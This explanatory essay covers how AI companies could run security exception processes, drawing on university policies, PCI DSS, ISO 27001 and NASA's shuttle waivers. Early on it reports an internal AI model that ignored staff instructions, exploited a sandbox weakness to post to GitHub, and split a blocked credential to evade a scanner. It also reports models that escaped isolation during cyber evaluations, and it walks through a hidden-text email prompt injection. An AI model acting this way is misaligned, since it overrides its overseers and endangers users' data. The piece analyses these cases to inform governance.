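# Exception processes for security decisions at AI companies

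## What is a security exception?

A security exception is documented permission to depart from a named security requirement, for a stated scope and period. Banks, hospitals, universities and software companies all grant them. Suppose a company requires every employee to log in with a physical key, but one laboratory machine is too old to read the key. Someone with the authority to grant exceptions lets the laboratory use a password and a phone code until the machine is retired in March. Everyone else still needs the key, and the laboratory will need it too from April.

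AI companies can also use security exceptions for decisions with more at stake. A *security objection* is a statement by the people responsible for security that a launch, training run or test should not go ahead as planned. Managers can then fix the problem, wait, or go ahead anyway. An exception process is the company's procedure for going ahead anyway, with a record of the override, a limit on how long it lasts and a named person who is accountable for the risk.

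### What comes before a security team

A security team writes requirements, reviews designs against them, looks for weaknesses and responds when someone breaks in. It uses *controls*, which are technical or organisational measures that lower a risk, such as login checks, network isolation and monitoring. It is rarely in charge of the product or the launch date. When it has a firm say, it usually gets it from a *launch gate*, a point in the release process that nobody can pass without a recorded security decision.

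Some security decisions at AI companies would be familiar at any software company, such as whether to release a product to customers or whether to let an engineer read real customer conversations to track down a fault. Others concern model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model without the cost of training it and without the safeguards its maker runs with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts model weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logging and approval by more than one person. A researcher who wants to move weights to a faster cluster without those protections is asking for an exception, even if no one calls it that.

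Two further kinds of decision arise because an AI model under test can take actions. Companies train and evaluate new models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach outside them. They do this partly because a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training, as OpenAI explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Companies also monitor their internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) says this monitoring is meant to let staff step in before an incident grows.

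OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode involving both controls. Staff had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which takes entries through GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results to GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them at run time. OpenAI paused internal access, added a monitor that reviews entire sessions, and later restored limited access.

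Such controls interrupt work. OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each interruption gives a research team with a deadline a small reason to ask for an exception.

Security decisions can come well before a product reaches customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

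### The email assistant

A hypothetical company is about to launch an email assistant that reads customers' messages, summarises them and sends replies. The security team objects because of the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them.

Email is an easy way for an attacker to reach an AI agent, because anyone can send it. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), from the small software developer Considus, compares the inbox to a dialogue box that strangers can write into, and points out that an AI agent can't cleanly separate what its user wants from what a message contains. An attacker could exploit this in the invented product by sending a customer a dull newsletter with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to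 find the latest bank statement and forward it to a certain address. The customer never opens the newsletter, but the next morning asks for a summary of the night's mail. The assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else and forwards the bank statement, while the customer sees only a tidy summary.

Attackers already try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related methods for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

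The invented company has a written requirement that no assistant may send anything out of a customer's account without the customer's approval. The product as built does not meet it. Security asks for three weeks to add a confirmation screen that displays the recipient and the text and waits for the customer to press a button. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) similarly advises ordinary users to keep an assistant from sending mail without their approval. The confirmation step gives the customer a chance to stop the mail before it leaves, but it does not eliminate prompt injection. The model may still follow the hidden line and draft the message, and a customer in a hurry may approve it.

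The company has four choices.

| Choice | What the company does | Exception needed? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Pulls engineers off other work and finishes the confirmation step by the planned date, if they can | No | A customer approves a hostile message without reading it |
| Delay | Launches three weeks late, with the step in place | No | The same |
| Launch with restrictions | Launches on time to 500 volunteers; the assistant may write only to people the customer has written to before, and staff watch outgoing mail | Yes | An attacker who has taken over a known contact's account can still collect mail from those 500 mailboxes |
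| Launch as planned | Launches on time to everyone, without the step | Yes | The attack works on any customer's mailbox |

Companies sometimes wait. OpenAI, for example, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it tightened its controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. A company could also do the restricted launch without an exception by turning off the assistant's ability to send messages, so that it can only read and draft. That would meet the requirement if the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as loading a web image whose address contains the stolen text.

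### Objection, exception, compensating control, acceptance

People at work use these words loosely, and a good deal of trouble starts there.

The security team's request for three weeks is an objection, which managers can heed, answer or ignore. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives ignored them. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff were complaining about security before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

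A security exception allows a particular team to depart from a particular rule, in a specified setting, until a set date. For the restricted launch, it might allow the company to run the assistant without the confirmation step for the 500 volunteers for three weeks. Under rules that the University of Texas at Austin revised in November 2026, anyone who wants to make a university server reachable from the public internet needs an approved, unexpired exception, and a pending request is not enough. The exception covers only that exposure, so the owner must still fix known vulnerabilities and get separate approval for any other departure from the rules. Similarly, permission to launch the email assistant without a confirmation step would not allow its engineers to read customers' mail.

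A *compensating control* is a substitute measure that lowers the risk while the required control is missing. The restricted launch has two, the limit on recipients and the watch on outgoing mail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *compensating controls* as those that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Everyday usage is looser, so people can easily mistake a partial substitute for a full solution. Staff who watch outgoing mail may learn of a leak only after it has happened. Their work is useful because it shortens an attack, but it is hardly comparable to a screen that holds the message back. A manager who hears that compensating controls are in place still needs to know how much of the lost protection they restore.

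*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all controls, including compensating controls, are counted. NIST's entry on the term gives nearly the same definition. Residual risk includes the risk from any protection lost through an exception that compensating controls do not restore. *Risk acceptance* is a decision to tolerate a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so.

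The usual reference for that decision is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international standard known as ISO/IEC 27001. It sets requirements for managing information security in organisations of any size, and OpenAI describes its security programme as aligned with it. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to set criteria for accepting risks and identify who owns each risk. Clause 6.1.3(f) requires it to obtain the risk owners' approval of its plan for treating the risks and their "acceptance of the residual information security risks". The organisation must also keep documentation of the process.

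The standard assigns acceptance to the risk owner. An earlier ISO vocabulary, reprinted in the drilling industry's glossary under IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, defines that role as a person or entity with "the accountability and authority to manage a risk". An engineer who will take the blame for a leak but cannot move the launch date does not meet this definition, because they have accountability without authority. In a working exception process, the *risk owner* is a named person who answers for the residual risk and can spend money or stop work to reduce it. That is stricter than the ISO wording, which would also allow a committee or a department. Companies differ on which person should hold the role.

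An exception and a risk acceptance can each occur without the other. The ISO clause covers residual risks in general, including those that remain when everyone has followed every rule. If the company delays the launch and ships the confirmation step, some customers will still approve hostile messages, and the risk owner has to accept that risk even though nobody needed an exception. It is more dangerous to grant an exception when nobody has agreed to bear the risk. This happens if security permits the launch without the step and files the form, the head of product reads the permission as a finding that the launch is safe, and security assumes that the head of product has weighed the danger.

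### Why companies allow exceptions at all

A policy without exceptions fails partly because the people who write rules cannot foresee every case. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, acknowledges in its *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* that standard technologies are "not always feasible for a specific job function or company need". It discourages exceptions but grants them when the requester has a justifiable case and the resources to run the alternative properly.

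The University of Texas at Austin may grant a security exception when immediate compliance might disrupt critical operations, when an old system is being retired, or when another solution would protect equally well. It may also grant one when a better solution exists. That exception lasts until the university has reviewed the solution and can update the rule, so a team requesting it is also reporting that the rule is out of date. The last ground is a lack of resources, which almost any team with a deadline could claim.

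Some tests in AI development make sense only with protections turned down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company ran cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to test the full extent of its models' abilities. A rule that every model must always run with every safeguard on would have prevented that measurement. But departing from a rule can be unsafe even when there is a good reason for it. During these same evaluations, the models got past their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

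The other argument for exceptions is that people break a rule silently when they have no permitted way around it. If the email team has no one to ask, its manager can either miss the date or break the rule without telling anyone, which is easier until something leaks. If the manager can submit a form and get a decision within days, the departure from the rule is at least recorded in an *exception register*, the single log of all open, closed and refused exceptions. GitLab keeps a central log like this, which includes the compensating controls and approvals for each exception. The argument rests more on ordinary experience of deadlines than on measurement, though it is hard to see how security staff could correct a departure that nobody had told them about.

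If every exception request is approved and no exception ends, the requirement is no longer enforced in practice. One defence is *time-boxing*, which means giving every exception an end date after which the original requirement applies again. At GitLab, an extension takes a new request and a new approval. The arrangement to avoid is the *standing exemption*, which leaves a whole class of work outside a control with no end date and often no record. The email company could create one without making any major decision. A manager might remark that test versions do not need a security review, the next team might hear of it, and within a year half of the company's products could reach their first customers as test versions.

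Perhaps some requirements should be *non-waivable controls*, meaning that nobody inside the company may grant an exception to them. For example, the email company might let the assistant launch without its confirmation step but refuse all requests to run it without a log of the messages it sends. Without that log, the company could not tell after an attack which customers' mail had been stolen.

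## What does a well-run exception process do, step by step?

An exception begins with a request and ends when the company either meets the original requirement or decides again that it cannot. In between, security assesses the risk, the requesting team puts compensating controls in place, and someone with enough authority approves or rejects the request. The company then records the decision, enforces its limits and monitors the results. Most of the detailed procedures that are publicly available come from universities and public agencies, which tend to publish their rules.

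### From request to decision

A team that wants an exception writes down which requirement it wants to depart from, on which systems, why and for how long. Requiring a written request prevents people from treating a remark in a meeting as permission. At the University of Texas at Austin, the system's owner must authorise the request before it goes to the security office, so an engineer cannot commit a department to a risk its head doesn't know about. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center halts any request that lacks a business reason, a named signatory or another required field.

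This is also the easiest time to find a way to avoid the exception. An owner at Austin who wants a server on the public internet should first consider retiring it, turning off services nobody needs or moving it to a protected network. The email company could likewise launch an assistant that reads and drafts email but cannot send it. Its head of product declines because the company has advertised sending, and files a request for the restricted launch. The 500 volunteers are 5% of the company's 10,000 customers.

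The security team then writes its own assessment, so that the risk isn't judged only by the team trying to meet a deadline. Under Kean University's *Exception Management Policy*, the requester submits a risk analysis and information security staff validate it. Washington State University's *Control Exception Procedure* leaves more of the assessment to the people who run the system and own the data. They use a template for FAIR, a method for quantifying security risk, to jointly estimate how often a loss is likely and how much money it would cost.

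In an example with invented figures, the email company's security team estimates a 1 in 20 chance of a successful theft during the three-week restricted launch. It expects a theft to reach about five mailboxes before staff stop it, at $20,000 per mailbox for investigation and compensation. The probable loss is $100,000, and multiplying that by the 1 in 20 chance gives an expected loss of $5,000. A launch to everyone, with a 1 in 4 chance of losing 100 mailboxes, has an expected loss of $500,000. The comparison is useful, but the $5,000 could mislead on its own because it rests on a guess about how many attackers will try. Whoever decides also needs to see the $10 million loss that would result if staff missed the theft and all 500 mailboxes were stolen.

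Security should also write out the attack step by step, because a label such as "prompt injection risk" is too vague to test. When the email company's security engineer does this, they find that stolen text could also leave through web images, so they add a condition that the assistant may not load them.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) allows a compensating control when a business has a documented technical or business reason for not meeting a rule. The control must give a similar level of defence and go beyond what the standard already requires. For example, administrators' passwords must be encrypted in transit so that nobody can intercept them. A business that can't encrypt them can't rely on locking accounts after repeated wrong guesses, because a lockout doesn't prevent interception and the standard already requires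 it. But if a supplier has not yet patched a flaw, a business could compensate by isolating part of its network, admitting only the devices that need the connection and monitoring all traffic to it.

The email company's measures would fail this test because an attacker could still use a known contact's hijacked account. Someone has to accept this as residual risk.

The approver's seniority depends on the size of the risk. UT Health Science Center sets the approver by risk level, and the signatories in the University of Louisville's *Policy Exception Management Process* range from a department chair to the university's president. This keeps a team leader from accepting a risk that could ruin the whole organisation. The approver may grant less than the team requested. No one implements the exception until it is approved, as Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) requires in its *Exception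 Policy*.

### From the register to closure

The company enters the exception in a central register on the day of the decision. If each team keeps its own list, nobody may notice when two exceptions that are tolerable separately are dangerous together. For example, one team may have permission to send mail without a confirmation step while another has permission to delete its logs after a day. Together, these exceptions could let someone steal data by email and leave no record of it once the logs are deleted. At Washington State, even an approved exception is invalid until the system's owner has sent the completed package to the central security office.

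Engineers have to build an exception's limits into the system, because a register entry does not stop anyone from exceeding them. The email company lists the 500 accounts in a server setting, and the server blocks the assistant from sending for any other account. The setting expires automatically on the end date.

*The SFS Summer Research Study at UMBC* (2018) describes NetAdmin, a tool that opens the campus firewall for research machines. The IT department at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County began building it around 2005. Under the earlier manual procedure, exceptions were hard to monitor and hard to end on time, and NetAdmin made tracking them much easier. But because the tool could alter the firewall, students who examined it pointed out that a flaw might let an attacker expose machines that had nothing to do with research. The department had detected no compromises and state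 auditors were satisfied, but nobody had critically evaluated the tool's security before the students did.

Monitoring catches compensating controls that stop working after approval, for example because of a software update, and risks that grow. Austin asks for measures of success when a risk is significant. It also requires the owner of a public server to update or renew the exception if the server's services, ownership or risk change materially. WashU's *Policy 114 Information Security Exceptions* allows the security office to change an exception's status at any time after an incident or a change in risk.

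Closing an exception should require evidence. Washington State closes an exception when the owner has fixed the gap, no longer needs the exception or lets it expire without renewal, and it keeps the proof. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* covers the company's services under FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud products. It requires a fix to be running in the live service before anyone closes a request because of that fix, so a fix scheduled for the next release does not count. Without such a check, a team can close exceptions for gaps it has only planned to fix. If the team needs more time, approvers should treat renewal as a new decision.

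### The record for the email assistant

Organisations use different forms, but the fields below would let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision a year later. The names, dates and test results are invented.

| Field | Why it is there | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement waived | Keeps the permission from stretching to other rules | No assistant may send anything out of a customer's account without the customer's approval |
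| Exact systems | Lets engineers enforce the limit and auditors check it | The assistant's send function, for 500 listed volunteer accounts (5% of customers) |
| Business reason | Lets a later reader judge whether the reason still holds | The company has advertised a launch on 4 May, and the confirmation screen needs three more weeks |
| Attack made possible | Gives testers something definite to try | An attacker takes over the account of someone the customer has written to and sends a message with hidden instructions; the assistant forwards private mail to that account |
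| Likelihood and impact | Shows the approver the size of the risk | 1 in 20 over three weeks; probable loss five mailboxes ($100,000), worst case 500 ($10 million) |
| Compensating controls, with proof that they run | Separates working protection from promised protection | Server blocks mail to strangers: on 28 April the model tried to send such mail in 9 of 60 attacks, and the server blocked all 9. Web images off: the test server received no requests. Staff watch outgoing mail day and night: they found a planted leak in 14 minutes. Off-switch: it stopped sending on all 500 accounts in 2 minutes. An automatic test repeats the first check every hour |
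| Security's objection, in its own words | Stops a summary from softening it | "We advise against this launch. Staff will see a leak only after the mail has gone. We asked for three weeks and still think the company should wait." |
| Approver | Makes one person answerable | Ruth Hale, vice-president for consumer products, 30 April |
| Start and end | Brings the requirement back without a further decision | 4 May, 9 a.m., to 25 May, 9 a.m.; sending then stops automatically |
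| Exit plan | Shows whether the end date is realistic | Two named engineers finish the screen by 18 May and security tests it by 21 May; if it fails, the assistant only reads and drafts |

The entry for compensating controls is long because records tend to be vague about them. SimpleRisk's *Exceptions Management*, the manual for a risk-tracking product, calls the bare phrase "compensating controls in place" theatre. It also warns against exceptions that cover a whole production environment, because nobody can say later which systems they were for.

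Any staff member on watch may use the off-switch without asking a manager. They must use it if one message gets through to a stranger, if a customer reports mail they didn't send, or if the hourly test fails. Customers can still read mail and edit drafts afterwards, so a false alarm does little harm. The switch shortens an attack but can't recover mail that has already been sent.

The 5% limit caps how many mailboxes an attacker can reach, but three weeks without an incident would be little evidence that a full launch is safe, because attackers who may not bother with 500 accounts may well target 10,000. If Hale later wants to drop the confirmation screen because the trial went smoothly, that is a new request with a different risk.

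### Refusals, dissent and who may edit the log

The register should include refused requests. Otherwise a team refused by one manager can rephrase the request and take it to another. If a team goes ahead anyway, the recorded refusal also shows that it knew the request had been denied. Repeated refusals of the same request may mean that the rule should be reviewed.

Organizations differ in how they record decisions on exception requests. Kean requires a log of approved exceptions. At UT Health Science Center, a signatory who rejects a request must record the reason and tell the requester. SimpleRisk has no separate command for refusing a request, so the approver either leaves it pending or deletes it. The product's audit trail records deletions, but a refused request left pending looks the same as one that nobody has read.

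Security's dissent belongs in the record even when the executive approves the exception, because the outcome alone doesn't show how close the decision was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of an Anthropic risk assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude. The published review disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against a higher risk level, which readers could not have learned from the final level alone. Recording dissent also makes it hard for an approver to say afterwards that nobody warned them.

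The requester must not be able to edit an approved entry. Otherwise, after a leak, the head of product would have a strong reason to add accounts to the list the exception covers, and an investigator could not tell that the list had once been shorter. In ServiceNow's commercial compliance tool, the requester can change the stated reason only until approval, according to the guide *Request a policy exception using the Compliance Workspace*. In SimpleRisk, with the recommended setting on, any edit sends an approved exception back to pending. This surprises people who only meant to correct a typo, and an administrator can turn the setting off.

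An older and simpler US government rule comes from *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones* (Daniels, 2001), which told agencies never to change the first completion date they entered for fixing a weakness. New dates for intermediate steps go in a separate column, so anyone can see how often a team has moved a deadline. A register that accepts only additions works the same way, and it restrains security staff as well as requesters.

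An exception register is also a list of known security weaknesses. Daniels, then director of the Office of Management and Budget, advised agencies to describe weaknesses in general terms, and the office kept the plans it collected on a stand-alone computer. A company needs the details to enforce its exceptions, so it has to limit who can read them.

### How published processes differ

Daniels's memorandum set out the format of the *plan of action and milestones*, which US agencies use to track known security weaknesses. An agency writes the plan after finding a weakness, often in a system already in use. The plan lists who will fix the weakness, how the work will be funded and when it is due. One of Daniels's sample entries concerns a system that was running without written authorisation from management.

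A plan to fix a weakness is separate from permission to accept the risk. *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, from CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, lets staff either call a risk acceptable and write a justification, or call it unacceptable and plan a fix. The CMS handbook allows 15 days to fix or reduce a critical weakness, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one, starting from the day someone identifies it. If the team misses the date, the entry changes to "Delayed" and the team must explain why.

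CMS is also strict about the wording of plans. It rejects "Ensure that audit logs are periodically reviewed" as a milestone and replaces it with four dated tasks, from checking the policy to confirming with the system's owner that the reviews are happening. The email company's exit plan would also be better split into dated tasks, because "Finish the screen" omits the design work, the testing and who will do them.

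The PCI DSS worksheet has six headings: the constraint that prevents compliance, the substitute control, the objective, the added risk, how the business tested the control and how it will maintain it. It has no space for an end date or for an executive to accept the risk, because a valid substitute counts as meeting the requirement and so, in principle, no protection is lost. An assessor re-examines each substitute at each annual assessment. PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* adds that an assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it.

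| Process | Who decides | What the applicant supplies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | The requester's department or the policy's maintainers, then the policy's owner; appeals go through Legal to the chief executive and finance chief | A completed template, with compensating controls | On its end date; an extension needs new approval |
| University of Texas at Austin | The chief information security officer | Risk assessment, systems, type of data, other ways of managing the risk, expected length, review date | By a set date for public servers; the owner must renew before then |
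| Washington State University | The owners of the data; the central security office monitors | A table of affected controls, a loss estimate and a plan of action | After a fix, when the need ends, or on expiry |
| Kean University | Information security, with data owners where relevant; the chief information officer for high risks | Business reason, risk analysis, compensating controls, duration | After 12 months at most |
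| Plan of action at CMS | Staff plan the fix; a senior official may accept the risk separately | Tasks, resources, dates | After a verified fix or a separate acceptance |
| Worksheet of the PCI Security Standards Council | An assessor judges whether the substitute is good enough | The six headings above | No end date; yearly reassessment |

Washington State University's *Control Exception* requires an exception's owners to document it in a plan of action and milestones and get approval before it is valid, so nobody can get an exception without planning the fix. Kean requires compensating controls for every exception, so a protection can't be dropped without a substitute. GitLab has tracking labels for preset lengths, such as 30, 60 and 365 days, which make overdue exceptions easy to find.

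No AI company appears to have published a comparable process. Anthropic's public framework for managing severe risks from its models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has headings for risk reports, external review and governance, but none for exceptions. AI companies may well have internal procedures, but outsiders cannot check how they handle scope, dissent or expiry.

### When there is no time for the form

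At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, staff at the email company see signs that someone is stealing customers' mail. The engineer who can trace the theft needs to open the affected mailboxes, but company rules forbid this without prior written approval. If the process has no faster route for emergencies, the engineer must either wait for approval while the theft continues or break the rule.

In an emergency, the engineer can phone the on-call security officer and an on-call executive with authority over that level of risk. They agree which rule the engineer may set aside, for which mailboxes and until when. The security officer posts a short note of the terms to the register before the work starts, so that nobody has to rely on memory. Within a day, the executive completes the ordinary record, including any objection that security raised on the phone. The access ends automatically after three days. Nobody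 can extend it by phone, because emergency access is easy to forget once the crisis has passed.

The company should reserve the emergency route for cases where waiting would do more harm than departing from the rule. A launch date that managers set months ago does not qualify. Nobody needs emergency permission to use the off-switch, because using it restores the missing protection.

The published processes of GitLab, Austin and Kean don't describe an emergency route, and GitLab's procedure for federal systems doesn't allow exceptions to the procedure itself. Austin may grant a temporary exception when immediate compliance would disrupt critical operations, but the owner still has to submit the form and wait for approval. A company that runs AI agents around the clock will probably need a faster route, though a university may rarely need one.

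### What happens when the process is slow

All of this takes time, and people who can't wait tend to work around the process. Angela Sasse of University College London and several colleagues have documented this in interviews with employees. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits of complying for the employee, and those the employee expected for the company. They proposed that managers treat employees' willingness to comply as a budget that each demand draws on. Once it runs out, employees stop complying, even with rules that matter more than the one that used it up.

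*Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews in which 126 employees explained why they had not complied. Some did not know the rule or the risk. Others found compliance too burdensome, and some could not comply because the prescribed mechanism did not work.

The most detailed study is *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), which analysed 118 interviews with staff and lower or middle managers at the US and UK sites of a multinational company. "Shadow security" refers to the unofficial protections that employees devise when they believe they can't follow the official ones. All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 took active steps to protect it. Even so, 38 said that slow IT support or slow access procedures sometimes forced them to devise their own solutions, and 13 described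 people using colleagues' logins. One interviewee said that a new team member used other people's accounts for about four months and got his own access when he was about to leave.

These employees were mostly trying to be careful. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker and then deleted them, which may not stop someone from recovering the data. Line managers went along with such practices because they too put productivity first. Security staff usually couldn't see these practices, so the company had no record of the risks they created. Eight participants also said that when they reported security problems, nobody seemed to take notice.

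The study's participants volunteered through a company newsletter and all worked for one employer, so the 38 out of 118 can't serve as a rate for other companies. The interviewers did not press for confessions, which probably made the counts of workarounds too low. The 2014 analysis grew out of the 2013 one, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. The 2014 study also did not examine exception processes specifically, but waiting weeks for an exception is much like waiting weeks for a login, and people with launch dates are probably no more patient than people without them. Demjaha, Parkin and Pym add in *The boundedly rational employee* that employees decide whether and how to comply under pressure and with limited resources for working out the best option.

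Companies can make a formal exception process faster for small risks. Louisville accepts a short form for some minor, isolated exceptions. GitLab's federal procedure allows two business days for the technical review and two more for the compliance review, although the government official who decides may take up to 30 days. WashU promises a new timeline if its security office is going to miss the first one. When security misses a deadline, the request should go to a more senior manager. If it were approved automatically instead, requests would get the least scrutiny in the busiest weeks.

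Pre-approved patterns save more time. The email company could let any team test a new assistant on staff accounts for 30 days if the assistant cannot send mail outside the company and keeps full logs. A team that meets those conditions makes an entry in the register and starts the same day. Without the entry and the end date, the pattern becomes a standing exemption.

The workload can overwhelm reviewers too. GitLab has temporarily told staff not to file exception requests for certain flaws in components from the software supplier Red Hat, because of "significant resource strain". Staff must still label each flaw while they wait for GitLab to automate the requests, so the company keeps some record of what it has stopped reviewing.

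It is unclear how much these remedies reduce workarounds. Kirlappos and colleagues recommended making compliance easier, consulting the people who have to comply, and measuring the effects of security rules after introducing them. They had not tested these changes when they published, and were still negotiating trials with partner organisations.

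## How long should an exception last?

An exception should last as long as the planned fix needs, but no longer than the approver's risk assessment is likely to stay accurate. The email assistant's exception runs for three weeks because two engineers need about that long to finish and test the confirmation screen. If nobody can say when a fix will be ready, the company should still set an end date so that it has a fixed time to review the risk.

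### When the date arrives

Whether a time limit works depends on what happens if everyone forgets it. At 9 a.m. on 25 May, the email company's server stops the assistant from sending mail unless someone has approved a new exception. If sending instead continued until security switched it off, security staff would have to notice the date, raise the matter and perhaps argue with a head of product who outranks them. It is better to leave that work to the product team, which wants the exception and so has a reason to keep track of the date.

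The default also determines who has the burden of proof. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers asked for images of the space shuttle Columbia's wing after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Managers refused, wrongly leaving the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images they needed. The damaged wing failed on re-entry and all seven astronauts died. The Board concluded that in high-risk work "operations must be proved safe". An exception that continues until security staff can demonstrate harm puts them in the same position as those engineers.

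Restoring a requirement automatically can also cause harm. If a laboratory machine that can't read a login key is still in use when its exception ends, enforcing the rule may lock scientists out in the middle of an experiment. The approver should therefore choose a tolerable fallback when granting the exception. The email assistant goes back to reading and drafting, and the laboratory machine might keep running but lose its network connection. If the company could not accept the return of any version of the requirement, the exception was never temporary, and changing the rule would be more honest.

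Anyone who wants to extend an exception needs a new decision before it expires. Santa Clara University's *Policy Exception and Risk Assumption* (2013) gives every exception an expiry date and requires a review before that date to check whether the assumptions or business conditions behind it have changed. The university reapproves the exception only if it is still valid.

The original approver or someone more senior should decide whether to renew an exception. The total time since the first approval should determine who that is. Otherwise, if a team leader may approve 30 days and only a vice-president may approve a year, the team leader could grant twelve 30-day exceptions in a row without the vice-president knowing. A renewal request is also a sign that the exit plan has failed at least once, so the approver should ask which tasks slipped and why.

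### What the extra months cost

A small monthly risk adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a leak through the email assistant is 2% a month, much lower than the 1 in 20 over three weeks that the security team estimated for the restricted launch. The chance of getting through *n* months without a leak is then 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n. The last column assumes a compensating control that halves the monthly rate to 1%.

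| Length of exception | Chance of at least one leak at 2% a month | With a control that halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 3% |
| 6 months | 11% | 6% |
| 12 months | 22% | 11% |
| 24 months | 38% | 21% |

Halving the length of an exception reduces the total risk about as much as adding a control that halves the monthly risk. For example, six months with such a control carries about the same risk as three months without it. The shorter length is much easier to verify, because anyone can check when an exception ended, whereas nobody can be sure how much a control reduces the risk.

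The formula assumes that the months are independent and equally risky, but attacks don't follow that pattern. If a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in email, the risk rises in every later month, and a thief who succeeds once will probably come back. The same technique may also work against several of the company's exceptions at once, so they could all lead to breaches in the same month.

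The 2% monthly risk is a guess, and it may be an average of two very different situations. Suppose there is an even chance that no capable attacker has noticed the assistant, with a monthly risk of zero, or that one is working on it, with a monthly risk of 4%. The average for the first month is still 2%. Over two years, the chance of a leak is about 31%, a little lower than in the table, but it is 62% if the attacker exists. Six months without a leak only reduce the chance that there is an attacker from 50% to 44%, so a team that asks for a renewal because nothing has gone wrong so far is offering weak evidence.

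### How a register fills up

Long exceptions also accumulate. Under Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of open exceptions equals the number granted each month multiplied by the average number of months they last. A company that grants 12 a month will have an average of 36 open at a time if they last three months on average, and 216 if they last 18.

The law holds whether requests arrive evenly or in bunches, but it describes a long-run average when the overall flow is steady. A company that starts with an empty register and grants 18-month exceptions won't reach 216 for a year and a half, and by then the managers who chose the limit may have changed jobs.

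The number of combinations that might be dangerous together grows even faster. There are 630 pairs among 36 open exceptions and 23,220 among 216, which is more than any security team will review by hand.

### The shuttle's waivers

NASA had a register like this. It called its exceptions *waivers* and granted them when it could not redesign or replace a part that fell short of a requirement. At the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 4,222 of these were failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA had not reviewed more than 36% of these waivers, over 1,100 in all, for ten years.

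The Board took the neglected reviews as a sign that NASA was not watching for changes in risk. Only experts could use the waiver section of NASA's problem database effectively. The Board traced the loss to the foam strike and to how NASA had judged earlier strikes, so the neglected reviews do not show that an old waiver caused the accident. The unreviewed waivers were one symptom of a wider failure to re-examine accepted risks.

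Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that a two-year review after the accident had cut NASA's waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands concerned parts that no longer flew, systems since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. Most had been on the books since a purge that followed the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, so a single purge had not been enough to keep the register up to date. *Backstop*, a short news item from the month before flights resumed, put the remaining number at about 300.

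These totals are hard to reconcile. The Board's 3,233 covers only the most dangerous failures, while Kelly's figure covers every engineering and safety requirement. NASA's final plan for returning the shuttle to flight (NASA, 2007) started from an "original set of 650 waivers", about half of them related to electromagnetic interference. Some of the difference may come from how people counted, since one type of problem could generate hundreds of separate waivers. An exception register also needs a counting rule, because otherwise a team could appear to have halved its exceptions by merging entries.

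Most of the waivers that NASA retired had probably posed no danger for years, but they made the dangerous ones harder to see. An independent team that examined the programme after a near-disaster in 1999 had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made accepted risks "invisible" to the managers deciding whether to launch.

### Normalization of deviance

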